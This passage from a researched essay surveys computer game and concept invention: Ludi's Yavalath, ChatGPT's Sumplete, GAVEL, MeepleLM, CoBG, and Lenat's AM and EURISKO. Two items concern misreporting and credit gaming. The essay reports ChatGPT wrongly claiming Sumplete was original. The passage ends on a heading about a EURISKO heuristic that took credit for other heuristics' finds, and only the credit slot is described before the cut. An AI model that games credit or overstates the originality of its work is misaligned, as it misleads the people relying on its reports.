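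Nobody programmed threats, blocks or forced replies into Ludi. The tree for Yavalath contains a board and two ways of ending the game, with no element for any of them. Browne came nearest with a measure of how often players must make moves that harm their own position, but Nathan's account suggests that it did not predict which games people liked. *Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne's written prize entry, lists conflict between rules among several principles of good design that he never programmed into Ludi. He did write the keywords for lines, winning and losing, and he told the program to prefer lively contests. In Boden's terms the search was exploratory, since the language could express Yavalath from the beginning, but that does not mean anyone had noticed the game.

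Ludi also failed to find that White can win Yavalath by force after placing the first three pieces in a small triangle. Néstor Romeral Andrés, the owner of Nestorgames, pointed this out in 2011. Players had needed years and hundreds of games, perhaps thousands, to find it. Browne estimates that an exhaustive search would have had to look 13 moves ahead and examine more than 10¹⁸ moves. Ludi would have rejected Yavalath for favouring the first player if it had found the opening, but its simulated players were not good enough. The game works between strong human players because people added a swap rule, which lets Black take over White's side after White's first move, so White has no reason to open too strongly.

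### Whether the game is popular

The usual evidence for Yavalath's success comes from BoardGameGeek, a website where hobbyists rate games. In August 2011, Yavalath ranked 99th among its 4,365 abstract games, ahead of backgammon (112th) and Othello (267th) but well behind chess (45th) and Go (3rd). The ranking helped Browne win the gold medal at the 2012 Humies, an annual competition for results from evolutionary computing that compare well with human work. In the 2011 chapter, he explains that Yavalath is not "even remotely" as popular as backgammon, and that the ranking reflects the opinions of people who have tried each game.

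Not many people have tried it. BoardGameFYI, which republishes the website's figures without a date, gives Yavalath 7.10 out of 10 from 295 ratings and puts it 7,098th among board games of every kind. The website had more than 400,000 members in 2012, so fewer than one in a thousand have rated it. The two ranks are not directly comparable, because one covers abstract games only. The overall rank also depends heavily on the number of votes. According to *Adjusted BGG ratings*, the website adds roughly 1,000 imaginary votes of 5.5 to each game's real ones before ranking it. For Yavalath this gives

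(295 × 7.10 + 1,000 × 5.5) / 1,295 ≈ 5.9,

which is close to the 5.7 listed in BoardGameMatcher's *Yavalath*. The average of 7.10 is a better guide to how much its players like it, though they are a self-selected group. People who dislike abstract games seldom buy one in order to give it a low mark.

Most of what we know about players' reactions comes from Browne and his publisher, who both had an interest in the game's success. One survey participant played for over an hour, at first to beat the computer and then to explore. New players usually understand the rules immediately. They then discover with some delight that they can make an opponent waste a turn, and a little later that they can make the opponent lose. Romeral Andrés likes to teach Yavalath first at conventions. Casual players there do not much care that a computer invented it, but they would have expected a computer's game to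 be more complicated. In June 2011 an online tournament attracted 32 players from a dozen countries.

Other designers have built on Yavalath's idea, which may be a better sign than the ratings because designing a game takes more effort than rating one. Tritt, Cross, Tailath, Morro, Coffee and Epsilon all derive from Yavalath. In Cross, a player wins by connecting three non-adjacent sides of the board but loses by connecting two opposite sides first. BoardGameMatcher's *Yavalath & Co* describes a book of 15 games that people can play with a Yavalath set.

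Games by human designers rarely do better than Yavalath. BoardGameGeek lists more than 200 abstract games from 2007, and in 2012 its users rated only seven of them above Yavalath. People designed all the others, and hardly anyone outside the hobby could name one. Chess and Go had centuries to spread, whereas a new abstract game from a small publisher usually reaches a few hundred enthusiasts, even if it is excellent. If a popular game is one that the general public plays, Yavalath is not popular, but nearly every human designer has also failed to invent a popular game. If strangers only need to buy, enjoy and imitate a game for it to count as popular, a computer had invented one before the 2010 debate began.

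Ndengrod makes it harder to treat popularity as a measure of quality. Nestorgames published it as Pentalath, together with Yavalath. Players try to make five in a row and can capture groups of enemy pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. The two rules interfere with each other. For instance, a player who chases an enemy group along the edge forces it to grow into a line of four, and must then break off the chase to stop it from reaching five. Nelson and colleagues judge Ndengrod the deeper and better game, but expect it to remain players' second choice because beginners find it harder to learn.

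### Who invented Yavalath

BoardGameFYI names Browne as the designer, and its description of the game attributes the invention to his program. Browne's own web page, *Yavalath*, credits Ludi. The work divides roughly as follows:

| Part of the work | People | Ludi |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rules | Browne wrote more than 200 keywords | Could not add any |
| Source games | Browne chose 79 | None |
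| New rule sets | None | Selected parents, crossed and mutated them, and discarded failures |
| Standard of quality | Browne devised the measures; players' preferences determined which counted | None |
| Applying the standard | Players compared the last 19 games | Played and measured the games, rejected 1,370 and ranked 19 |
| Publication | People chose two games, renamed Ndengrod, and gave Yavalath the swap rule and a three-player version | Supplied the name "Yavalath" |

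Browne told Nathan that the only manual input was the choice of source games. That fairly describes the two weeks when the programs ran, but it leaves out the earlier years he spent writing the language and the measures. The final choice of which games to publish also mattered. Ludi ranked Yavalath fourth, so a publisher who wanted two games and relied on that ranking would not have chosen it.

Browne wrote Ludi, but he did not know Yavalath before the program produced it, and he could not have worked it out from his code without doing the same search. It would therefore be too quick to call him the real inventor. Ludi recombined rules that somebody else had supplied, but that does not count against it, because most of the 484 people who made up grid games for Collins and colleagues did the same, and nobody doubts that those games were theirs.

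When Yavalath appeared, the designer Dieter Stein announced that he had once worked on a similar idea, called Quarti, but had never found rules that made it work. Browne concludes that Ludi succeeded where an experienced human had not. But the anecdote also shows that a human had independently come up with much the same idea. The program's advantage was that it could try the idea with many boards and line lengths.

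Ndengrod works well without a ko rule, which Go needs to stop players from capturing and recapturing the same stone for ever. Browne investigated why and found that hexagonal grids make the rule unnecessary. He hadn't known this, and later wrote a paper about it. He and his publisher had also moved the game from its original trapezoidal board to Yavalath's hexagonal one to sell the two games as a set. Players later found that Ndengrod was better on the original board, whose sharp corners allow more varied tactics.

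Ludi had no understanding of why either feature helped, and this limited its ability to repair a flawed game. In Lammothm, one of its failures, players use Go's rule of capture and try to connect opposite sides of a square board. It is a poor game because pieces also connect diagonally. Without that rule it would be Gonnect, which Nelson and colleagues count among the very best connection games. A person who played Lammothm a few times might well have noticed the problem and fixed it. Ludi could only give the game a low score, and the mutation that would have fixed it never occurred.

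It is probably fairest to credit Ludi with Yavalath and Browne with making Ludi able to find it. He defined which games the program could generate and, with help from the survey participants, how it should rate them. He said that working out how to rate them was the hardest part of the project. When Nathan asked whether he was tempted to run Ludi for longer on faster computers, he replied that it was "depressingly limited" in the games it could express and play well. Instead, he was building a broader language, Ludii, in which the later program GAVEL writes its games.

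## Board games designed with language models

Browne's two main difficulties with Ludi were that its language could express few kinds of game and that a game's quality is hard to measure. More recent projects use large language models to address both. A language model is trained to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text, including the rules of many games and players' opinions of them. Its proposals therefore tend to make more sense than random crossings of rule trees, but it is harder to know whether they are new.

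### Sumplete and the problem of checking novelty

In early 2023 Daniel Tait, a programmer, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to recommend puzzles for someone who enjoys Sudoku. Tait (2023) recounts that he already knew everything on the list, so he asked for a new puzzle. ChatGPT first proposed a Sudoku with a maze, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT ‘invented’ a game that already exists, then plagiarized itself*. Its fourth proposal was "Sum Delete", which Tait liked. ChatGPT wrote a playable version in 30 seconds. After revising it with ChatGPT for a few hours, Tait put the puzzle online as Sumplete, a name that also came from ChatGPT.

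The player gets a grid of numbers, with a target for each row and column, and must cross out numbers until the rest add up to the targets. Here is a small example:

```
 2   5   3  |   5
 4   1   6  |   7
 3   2   4  |   7
------------
 5   1  13
```

The top row can add up to 5 with the 5 alone or with the 2 and the 3. But the middle column must add up to 1, so the 5 must be deleted. Keeping 1 and 6 in the second row and 3 and 4 in the third completes the puzzle. Large grids can be very hard. *Sumplete is Hard, Even with Two Different Numbers* (Ruangwises, 2023) proved that deciding whether a grid has a solution is NP-complete, even if it contains only 1s and 3s. This means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large grid, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

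ChatGPT had told Tait that Sumplete was original. He asked readers whether they had played anything similar, and some had. Within minutes, Digital Trends found Summer, a 2020 Android game with the same rules. Other players pointed to Rullo, which Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Claimed It Invented a New Puzzle Game. The Truth Is Complicated* dates to 2019. According to the App Store listing for *Rullo*, players remove numbers until each row and column adds up to the number in its box, which is exactly how Sumplete works. Half a year later, Ruangwises still introduced Sumplete as famous for its origin in ChatGPT.

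It is unclear whether ChatGPT copied the puzzle or reinvented it. The Digital Trends reporter asked ChatGPT to code "a game called Sumplete" and got the same puzzle without describing any rules. He suspected that the model had somehow drawn on Tait's version. However, he had already asked it about Sumplete, and apparently Summer, in the same conversation, and the name itself suggests sums. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT takes on Wordle*, a reporter used Tait's prompt and got a different puzzle, in which every row and column of a grid must contain the letters A to F once. An AI specialist told Digital Trends that people had probably invented something as simple as Sumplete several times, and that a model could easily do the same.

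Reinventing a game independently would still deserve credit. Peirce and Mitchell get credit for reinventing Frege's quantifiers because historians can establish roughly what they had read. OpenAI has not published the text that ChatGPT learned from, so outsiders cannot check whether it reinvented Sumplete or had read about the game.

Whether two games count as the same is partly a matter of choice. Gizmodo traces Summer and Rullo back to Kakuro, a number crossword, but Kakuro players write numbers in rather than cross them out. *Number Sums*, an App Store game, uses the crossing-out rule and adds coloured regions with their own totals. One could call it a new puzzle or a variant of Rullo.

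Even identical games can look completely different. Suppose a program proposes that two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9, without repeating any, and that the first to hold three numbers adding up to 15 wins. This game has no board and no lines, but it is noughts and crosses. To see why, write the numbers in a square:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

The eight lines of the square are the only eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9. Searching rulebooks for similar wording would never reveal this, so a good check has to compare the possible positions and moves. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of programs that play many games, describes a similar check on 360 games coded from rules on Wikipedia, which made sure that no two had identical positions, moves or payoffs. But this check would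 count noughts and crosses on a slightly larger board as a different game. It also covers only games already in the collection, so it could miss a match with a game like Rullo, which was in an app store.

No search can fully confirm that a game is new, because a single earlier example that the search missed would refute the claim. It is safer to say that the game is new compared with a particular collection.

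### GAVEL: inventing games by filling gaps

*GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) combined a language model with evolutionary search to write games in Ludii, Browne's broader successor to Ludi's language. The Ludii collection contained 1,182 games from around the world, compared with the 79 Browne had described for Ludi.

Todd and colleagues removed puzzles, experimental games, very long descriptions and mancala games, which are structured differently from the others. They replaced the names of games and pieces with neutral labels. They then set aside 14 varied games as starting points for the search and used the other 574 for training.

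The training consisted of filling gaps. Written in a simplified notation, one exercise might look like this:

```
(game
    (players 2)
    (board ________ )
    (end (line 3) wins))
```

If the original was noughts and crosses, the right answer is "(square 3)". The 574 games yielded 49,968 exercises of this kind. Todd and colleagues used them to train CodeLlama-13b, an existing model for writing code. The training took about 40 hours on one graphics processor.

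A model that had learned to restore missing rules perfectly would never invent new ones, so GAVEL removes parts of the 14 games that the model has not seen. If the model fills a gap with something plausible but different from the original, the result is a new game.

Ordinary evolutionary search can end up with hundreds of variants of one successful game. GAVEL avoids this with an archive that keeps the best game of each kind. Ludii describes every game by 510 features, such as whether the two sides have different pieces. The researchers condensed these features into two numbers, which they used as coordinates on a 40 × 40 map of 1,600 cells. A new game enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. A mediocre connection game can therefore stay in the archive even when it also holds an excellent chess-like game, and later changes may improve it.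 The map is crude, because its two numbers capture only about 28 per cent of the variation in the features.

### GAVEL's fitness test

At each step, GAVEL picks three games from the archive and makes three altered versions of each, so a run of 500 steps produces 4,500 candidates. It first rejects those that do not work as programs or allow no moves. Programs that choose moves at random then play each remaining game 100 times. GAVEL rejects a game if one side wins far more often than the other, or if players have a choice of moves in fewer than half of the positions.

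Only then do better players take over. They use Monte Carlo tree search, with a quarter of a second per move, and play the game ten times against each other and ten times against a random player. The results give six scores between 0 and 1:

- **Balance:** how close the two sides' win rates are.
- **Decisiveness:** the share of games that do not end in a draw.
- **Completion:** the share of games that reach an end.
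- **Agency:** the share of turns on which the player has more than one legal move.
- **Coverage:** the share of the board that pieces occupy at some point.
- **Strategic depth:** how often the better player beats the random one.

The overall fitness is the harmonic mean of these scores:

fitness = 6 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₆)

A game with five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has a harmonic mean of 6 / (5/0.9 + 1/0.1) ≈ 0.39, while its plain average is 4.6 / 6 ≈ 0.77. The harmonic mean suits the purpose because a serious fault can ruin a game whatever its other merits. For example, having pieces that use the whole board does not make up for the first player nearly always winning.

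The formula gives noughts and crosses a very low fitness score. If all ten games between good players end in draws, decisiveness is 0, which GAVEL raises to 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. Even with perfect scores for everything else, the fitness would be 6 / (5 + 100) ≈ 0.06.

Ten matches are also very few. In a perfectly fair game without draws, one side or the other will win at least seven out of ten matches about a third of the time by luck. Because the archive keeps whichever game scores higher, it will tend to favour games that scored well by luck.

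GAVEL's evaluator is a step back from Ludi's in one respect, because it leaves out Browne's measures of drama and uncertainty. Those measures require a way to judge who is ahead in the middle of a game, which Todd and colleagues considered infeasible for the wide variety of games in Ludii. Their six scores measure whether a game functions, with very little indication of whether anyone would enjoy it.

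### What GAVEL produced

Todd and colleagues compared GAVEL with two simpler methods, which also produced 4,500 candidates per run. In pure sampling, the same trained model made a single change to one of the 14 starting games each time. The other method used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that is now long out of date. It received the 14 games with a request to modify one of them. The table gives the number of map cells filled, averaged over three runs:

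| Cells containing | GAVEL | Pure sampling | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game that passes the basic tests | 118 | 89 | 85 |
| A game with fitness above 0.5 | 107 | 83 | 81 |
| A game that passes, where Ludii has none | 27 | 15 | 17 |
| A game with fitness above 0.5, where Ludii has none | 22 | 11 | 15 |

GAVEL's lead in the upper two rows is statistically significant. Its lead over pure sampling is the more informative one because both methods used the same model, so it suggests that building on earlier changes helps. In the lower two rows, which come closest to measuring novelty, GAVEL's lead could be due to chance.

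The researchers also tried a version that learned from its successes which kinds of rule were most worth changing, a small step towards a system that improves its own method. It did significantly worse than random choice on total fitness across the archive.

People who knew the Ludii collection well then tried out promising games, and the researchers put three of them online. Havabu is a version of Havannah, in which players form loops or connect sides of the board, and it adds another game's restriction on where pieces can be placed. HopThrough changes Breakthrough, a race to get a pawn to the far side of the board, so that pieces can move only by hopping over each other. In YavaGo, which comes from Yavalath, five in a row wins, four in a row loses, and players can capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go.

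These rules interact. In a sample game between two programs, White blocks a threat, and Black captures the blocking pieces with a move that also creates a second threat. But YavaGo is in effect a cross between Ndengrod and Ludi's other published game, which makes its combination of rules less surprising.

Todd and colleagues call their human analysis preliminary. It relied on a few experts and included no survey of ordinary players, so there is less evidence that people enjoy GAVEL's games than there is for Ludi's.

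The GAVEL paper also acknowledges that many games contain rules that do nothing. For example, the model may include dice in the equipment without any rule that uses them. *Boardwalk* (Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) calls such elements introns, a term from genetics. Ludii cannot report which rules took effect during a game, so GAVEL has no easy way to find introns. Rejecting them might also do harm, because a later change could give the dice a purpose, whereas a human designer normally has one in mind when adding them.

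GAVEL's games also resemble one another because they all descend from the same 14 games. Todd and colleagues think such systems may be most useful as partners for human designers, who are better at seeing which small changes would make a promising game entertaining.

### Learning what players like

GAVEL could not measure enjoyment, but players describe it in reviews. In *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict reviews from a rulebook alone. They collected 1,727 rulebooks and selected 150,000 informative reviews from 1.8 million. Game designers often distinguish a game's mechanics (the written rules), its dynamics (what happens when people play) and its aesthetics (what players feel). The model learned to reason in that order, from the rules to the likely course of play and then to a player's reaction.

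It does this separately for five types of player. Talisman, for example, is an adventure game that depends heavily on dice. Reviewers who care most about story gave it an average of 7.1 out of 10, while those who care most about well-constructed rules gave it 3.4. Ludi and GAVEL give each game a single score, so they cannot represent this disagreement.

On 207 games it had not seen, MeepleLM predicted the average rating with an error of 0.66 points, compared with 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A version that received no rulebook did almost as well, with an error of 0.70. Most games get fairly similar ratings, so a model can do well by guessing typical ones.

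Ranking the games is a better test. The researchers used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. MeepleLM reached 0.28 and GPT-5.1 reached 0.26. Ignoring ties, each model put roughly 63 or 64 out of 100 pairs of games in the right order, compared with 50 for guessing. Without the rulebook, MeepleLM's τ was practically zero. Rulebooks therefore contain some information about how much people will like a game, but neither model could extract much of it.

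Ten people also compared reviews by the two models without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred MeepleLM's about three times out of four. They judged how authentic and useful the reviews seemed, but didn't test whether the reviews correctly predict if a new game will be good.

### CoBG and its critic

Later in 2026, most of the same researchers presented CoBG, a design assistant built around a critic of this kind. It interviews a designer, turns the answers into a structured draft, writes a rulebook and revises it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *COBG*, trained the critic on 180,000 reviews and then taught it to find specific flaws. They used about 5,000 faults that GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, had planted in real rulebooks, for instance by deleting a cost or a limit. They added about 2,000 complaints that at least three reviewers had made independently, and about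 800 highly ranked rulebooks as examples without flaws.

The revision then works like this:

1. The critic looks for a flaw in the rulebook. If it finds none, the process stops.
2. Another model writes five revised versions.
3. The critic compares them with one another and picks the best.
4. This version replaces the current rulebook only if the critic prefers it, whichever of the two it reads first. Otherwise the process stops.
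5. The process repeats for up to three rounds.

One designer with eight years' experience brought an unfinished idea for an economic game. The critic flagged that the draft rulebook set no exchange rate for trades between players, so they could collude to force a draw. After two rounds, the rulebook included a market rule and the critic flagged no further problems. The designer said other such tools usually just praised his design.

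Some of the results come from the same critic that chose which revisions to keep. Across 207 test games, revision raised the critic's average rating of CoBG's rulebooks from 6.95 to 7.08, close to the 7.12 it gave the published rulebooks for the same games. The share of rulebooks in which the critic found no flaw rose from 30 to 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the published ones. These results therefore do not establish that CoBG's rulebooks have fewer faults than published ones.

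Human readers provide better evidence. Ten people each described five games they would like to see, and an expert interviewed them and wrote 50 drafts. CoBG and GPT-5.4 each turned every draft into a rulebook, with GPT-5.4 following the same revision process but acting as its own critic. Six designers and experienced players then compared the rulebooks without knowing which system wrote them. They preferred CoBG's in 38 cases and GPT-5.4's in 6, with 6 ties. CoBG clearly did better at writing rulebooks, but people had supplied the ideas and the drafts.

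In a further comparison, GPT-5.4 wrote and revised all the rulebooks, with either CoBG's critic or GPT-5.4 itself criticising them. The readers preferred the versions guided by CoBG's critic in 29 cases and the self-criticised versions in 11, with 10 ties. Because only the critic differed, this is the best evidence that the training of CoBG's critic made a difference.

### Clearer rules, but not clearly better games

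Readers can miss problems in a rulebook that appear as soon as people play. The researchers therefore turned 12 pairs of rulebooks into paper prototypes, and groups of three played them using only the rules. An observer counted how often a group had to stop and search for, invent or vote on a ruling. This happened 1.2 times per session with CoBG's games and 3.0 times with GPT-5.4's. Of the 36 stops in GPT-5.4's games, 15 came from cases the rulebook did not cover, such as ties or running out of a shared supply.

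The players also rated CoBG's rules as clearer than GPT-5.4's, at 5.6 against 4.2 out of 7. They were slightly more willing to play CoBG's games again (4.9 against 4.4) and finished more of them (11 out of 12 against 8 out of 12), but both differences could be due to chance.

Another test suggests why the rules improved more than the enjoyment. CoBG and GPT-5.4 each tried to fix complaints that real players had made about published games, and human readers judged the results. CoBG resolved 41 of 70 complaints about the written rules, and GPT-5.4 resolved 25. For complaints about how a game feels to play, which depend most on taste, each resolved 8 of 30.

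A separate study asked 30 people to design a game with CoBG: 10 designers, 15 hobbyists and 5 novices. Twenty-four of the 30 said that the critic found flaws they would have missed, and 19 said that the dialogue made it easier to start. The 22 participants who had used language models before repeated the task with GPT-5.4. They rated the helpfulness of CoBG's feedback at 6.0 out of 7 and GPT-5.4's at 4.3, although three of them preferred GPT-5.4 for coming up with ideas. The designers accepted 78 per cent of the flaws that the trained critic reported.

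### Combining simulated play with a critic

GAVEL tests games by playing them, which can show that the first player nearly always wins but not whether players will be bored. CoBG's critic can predict boredom from a rulebook, without playing the game. A human designer does both, and a program could combine the two methods if it could turn a rulebook in ordinary English into playable code.

Language models have become better at turning written rules into working programs. Becker and colleagues gave three models the rules of 12 existing games, with disguised names, and asked for working programs. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 20 error-free programs in 36 attempts, and no model got Nine Men's Morris completely right. Later in 2025, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues had a model write code from both the rules and records of play, so that a search program could play the game (*Code World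 Models for General Game Playing*). They tested ten games, including four they had invented for the purpose. In nine of the ten, their program played at least as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. The 360 games in *Modular Discovery* also began as written rules.

Describing rules in English could remove one of Ludi's main limits, its fixed list of keywords, because English can express almost any rule. But being able to express a new kind of rule doesn't guarantee inventing one. The researchers created CoBG's training examples largely by moving existing games to new themes and combining mechanics from two games. GAVEL's three showcased games also recombine familiar rules. In this respect, both systems resemble Ludi and most of the 484 people who invented grid games in a few minutes.

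These projects also offer little evidence that their games are popular. Sumplete attracted the most attention, but its rules were not new. GAVEL's three games are available online, but there is no survey of their players, and only 12 people took part in CoBG's playtests. Yavalath's following is modest, but it is better evidence that strangers want to play a machine-designed game.

Finding out whether a game is deep takes even longer. Players needed years to discover that White can force a win in Yavalath. CoBG's testers played each game once, so Li, Sun and their co-authors describe balance and long-term enjoyment as untested.

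## AM and EURISKO, programs that invented concepts and then their own heuristics

Todd and colleagues tested a version of GAVEL that learned which kinds of rule were most worth changing, but it did worse than one that chose at random. EURISKO, a much older program, went further and could rewrite the heuristics (rules of thumb) it used to choose what to try next. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, was building it by 1976. It grew out of AM, a program he had written for his doctorate to invent mathematical concepts.

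### Concepts, heuristics and an agenda

Lenat (1976) describes AM, a program that starts with 115 simple concepts, such as set, equality and union, and about 250 heuristics. It has no concept of number or proof. It also has no theorem to reach or problem to solve, so it continues until it runs out of time or memory.

Each concept is a frame, a data structure with about 25 labelled slots, most of them empty at first. Here is a shortened version of the frame for prime numbers after AM had worked on it:

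```
name:             prime numbers
definition:       numbers with exactly two divisors
examples:         2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17
specialisations:  odd primes, prime pairs
conjectures:      unique factorisation, Goldbach's conjecture
worth:            800 (out of 1,000)
```

Each of AM's tasks was to fill in or check one slot of one concept. Thousands of tasks were possible at any moment, but a typical run had time for only about 200, so the results depended almost entirely on which tasks AM did first. AM therefore kept an agenda, a list of tasks with reasons for doing each and a number for each reason. It combined a task's numbers by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so reasons of 100, 100 and 200 gave about 245. It then adjusted the result for the worth of the concept involved and carried out the task with the highest priority.

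AM worked by applying heuristics, which could fill a slot, create a new concept or add a new task to the agenda. One heuristic was to try to generalise any concept that had very few examples, because a less restrictive concept might be more interesting.

### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat lists 256 tasks from one of AM's best runs. This is how the program got from sets to primes:

1. **Equality (task 41).** AM looked for examples of equal collections and found very few.
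2. **Same size (task 42).** The heuristic about rare examples had AM generalise equality. One of the results was "has the same size as".
3. **Numbers (task 44).** AM applied an operation called Canonize, which looks for a standard form such that two collections have the same size exactly when their standard forms are equal. The answer was to replace every element with the letter T, so that (a b c) becomes (T T T). These rows of Ts are the natural numbers.
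4. **Arithmetic (tasks 45 to 57).** AM restricted its operations on collections to rows of Ts, which gave addition and subtraction. Multiplication followed from another operation that builds new operations out of old ones.
5. **Divisors (tasks 90 to 144).** A heuristic recommended looking at the inverse of an interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication lists all the ways of writing a number as a product, and AM derived the divisors from it.
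6. **Primes (tasks 149 to 152).** Another heuristic recommended extreme cases, so AM collected the numbers with no divisors, one, two and three. It found no number without divisors and only one number, 1, with a single divisor. The numbers with two are the primes.

AM then found that every example with three divisors was the square of a number with two. For instance, 49 has the divisors 1, 7 and 49, and its square root, 7, has 1 and 7. This unexpected connection raised the worth of both concepts. AM later conjectured the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In one run AM predicted that this conjecture would be "cute but useless", because it is about addition and AM had defined primes through division.

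The fourth step was easier than it sounds. With 3 written as (T T T) and 5 as (T T T T T), operations that Lenat had supplied for collections of any kind turn into arithmetic:

| Operation on collections | Result for 5 and 3 | Meaning for numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Put both together | 8 Ts | Addition |
| Keep what they have in common | 3 Ts | The smaller number |
| Remove the second from the first | 2 Ts | Subtraction |

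### What AM found and where it stopped

Lenat estimated that the new concepts included 25 winners, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losers, such as the set of even primes, which has one member. Mathematicians already knew nearly all the winners. AM is not a counterexample to the 2010 claim about symbolic logic either, because it defined concepts in a notation Lenat had given it and could not prove anything about them.

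Rediscovery is also weaker evidence when the programmer knows the answer. Lenat warns that a programmer may unconsciously write heuristics that lead to what he already knows. But Lenat had not known about one of AM's concepts, the numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat thought AM was wasting its time on these numbers until it found a pattern in their prime factors. He then developed a small theory about them, and later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. Unlike ChatGPT with Sumplete, AM had no training texts it might have copied.

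Lenat also tested whether AM depended on carefully chosen numbers by setting the starting worth of every concept to 200. AM still made largely the same major discoveries in the same order, but took about three times as long. The choice of starting concepts mattered much more, and equality was especially influential. When he added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, AM defined parallel lines and similar triangles, among other things.

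Yet AM always stopped making progress soon after it reached prime numbers. It stopped exploring exponentiation because it found no obvious properties, and it never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, which are needed for much of number theory. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's article based partly on interviews with Lenat, reports that the program began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

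Lenat's first explanation was that AM had new concepts but no new heuristics to go with them. Its heuristics were about sets and objects in general, so it had to handle numbers with advice too vague for them. Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight" because people usually learn what to look for in a field by working in it. He tested the explanation by writing extra heuristics for AM, but according to Johnson they raised the share of good concepts only slightly.

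### Heuristics that apply to heuristics

Lenat wanted the program to find the missing heuristics itself. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, he reasons that a program can explore a field on its own only if it can observe the results of its experiments. A program can propose an experiment in molecular biology, but somebody has to carry it out. Experiments in mathematics, programming and games can run entirely inside the machine. So can experiments on heuristics, because a program can record what happens when it uses them.

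But working inside a machine limits what a program can discover. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, points out that a program experimenting in a simulator of Newton's physics could never get beyond Newton's physics, however many experiments it ran. It could not arrive at relativity, as Hassabis's test requires, because nothing in the simulator would be relativistic.

The same paper describes how EURISKO was supposed to work. Like AM, it gathers examples, looks for regularities, tests hypotheses and defines new terms. It must also occasionally form new heuristics from what it has learned and, more rarely, change its representation, the notation in which it stores its knowledge.

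To make this possible, Lenat stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a frame with slots. EURISKO could then do anything to a heuristic that it could do to a concept. For example, one rule was that a concept with very few examples needs generalising. A heuristic's examples are the occasions on which it has applied, so a heuristic that hardly ever applied was a candidate for generalising. The program could loosen its condition and see whether the new version did better. The rule could also apply to itself, since it was a heuristic too.

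How well such changes work depends on what the slots contain. Lenat gives the example of three rules for cleaning up chemical spills, which recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, a program might replace it with lye in all three rules. That works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where the lime only has to neutralise the acid. It fails for sulphuric acid, where the lime must also form an insoluble compound, which lye does not do. A program that stores the reason for each rule can identify which rules it can safely change, but one that stores only the rules cannot.

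EURISKO worked in several fields. In chip design it found a new kind of memory cell, though Lenat noted that one could build it most efficiently on a Möbius strip, a band with a twist in it. Lenat also gave EURISKO concepts about Lisp, the programming language he wrote it in, and it then modified parts of itself to make them more efficient. This is literally self-optimisation, but Johnson doesn't say how large the gains were.

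### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its fleet tournaments, each player designs up to about 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits, then fights the other players' fleets. Each ship requires about fifty decisions about features such as armour, engines, fuel and weapons. More armour protects a ship but makes it heavier and harder to manoeuvre.

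Lenat had never played Traveller. He talked to people about it and described 146 of its concepts to EURISKO, including acceleration and the meson gun. The program then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and adjusted the designs. At first it made random changes. Later it formed heuristics from the results, for example that smaller ships were better. It also revised the worth of concepts, lowering energy guns from 500 to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to resist them.

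After about 10,000 simulated battles, Lenat entered the resulting fleet in the national championship in San Mateo, California, in July 1981. Most entrants had about twenty fast, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle it lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20, leaving 46 against one. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship so agile that hardly any enemy could hit it. EURISKO had found the idea in a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round. The fleet won easily, and most opponents surrendered within minutes.

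Lenat ran the program overnight, read the results in the morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of its time. He put the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the value of most of them, while he saw the value of the rest. The percentages are only his impression, but he had good reason to exaggerate the program's share.

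EURISKO's Traveller fleets are closer to AlphaGo's move 37 than to the invention of Go. People had written the game's rules, and EURISKO could compare two fleets reliably by simulating a battle between them. It also formed heuristics about how to design fleets, which was new.

The 1982 tournament is better evidence that those heuristics were useful. The organisers changed the rules considerably and published the final version only about a week beforehand. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year, but that EURISKO could now apply general heuristics it had already learned. EURISKO won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if it entered and won a third time, and Lenat withdrew. EURISKO had apparently got better at designing and kept that advantage when the problem changed. But Lenat had also gained a year's experience, and he no longer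 had to describe the game from scratch. Only a run without the learned heuristics could show how much they contributed, and Johnson does not mention one.

### The heuristic that took credit for others' finds

Each concept in EURISKO had a slot called "My Creator", which at the start contained Lenat's name for every concept. When a heuristic produced a new concept, the program entered that heuristic's name instead, so it could reward heuristics whose concepts turned out to be valuable.

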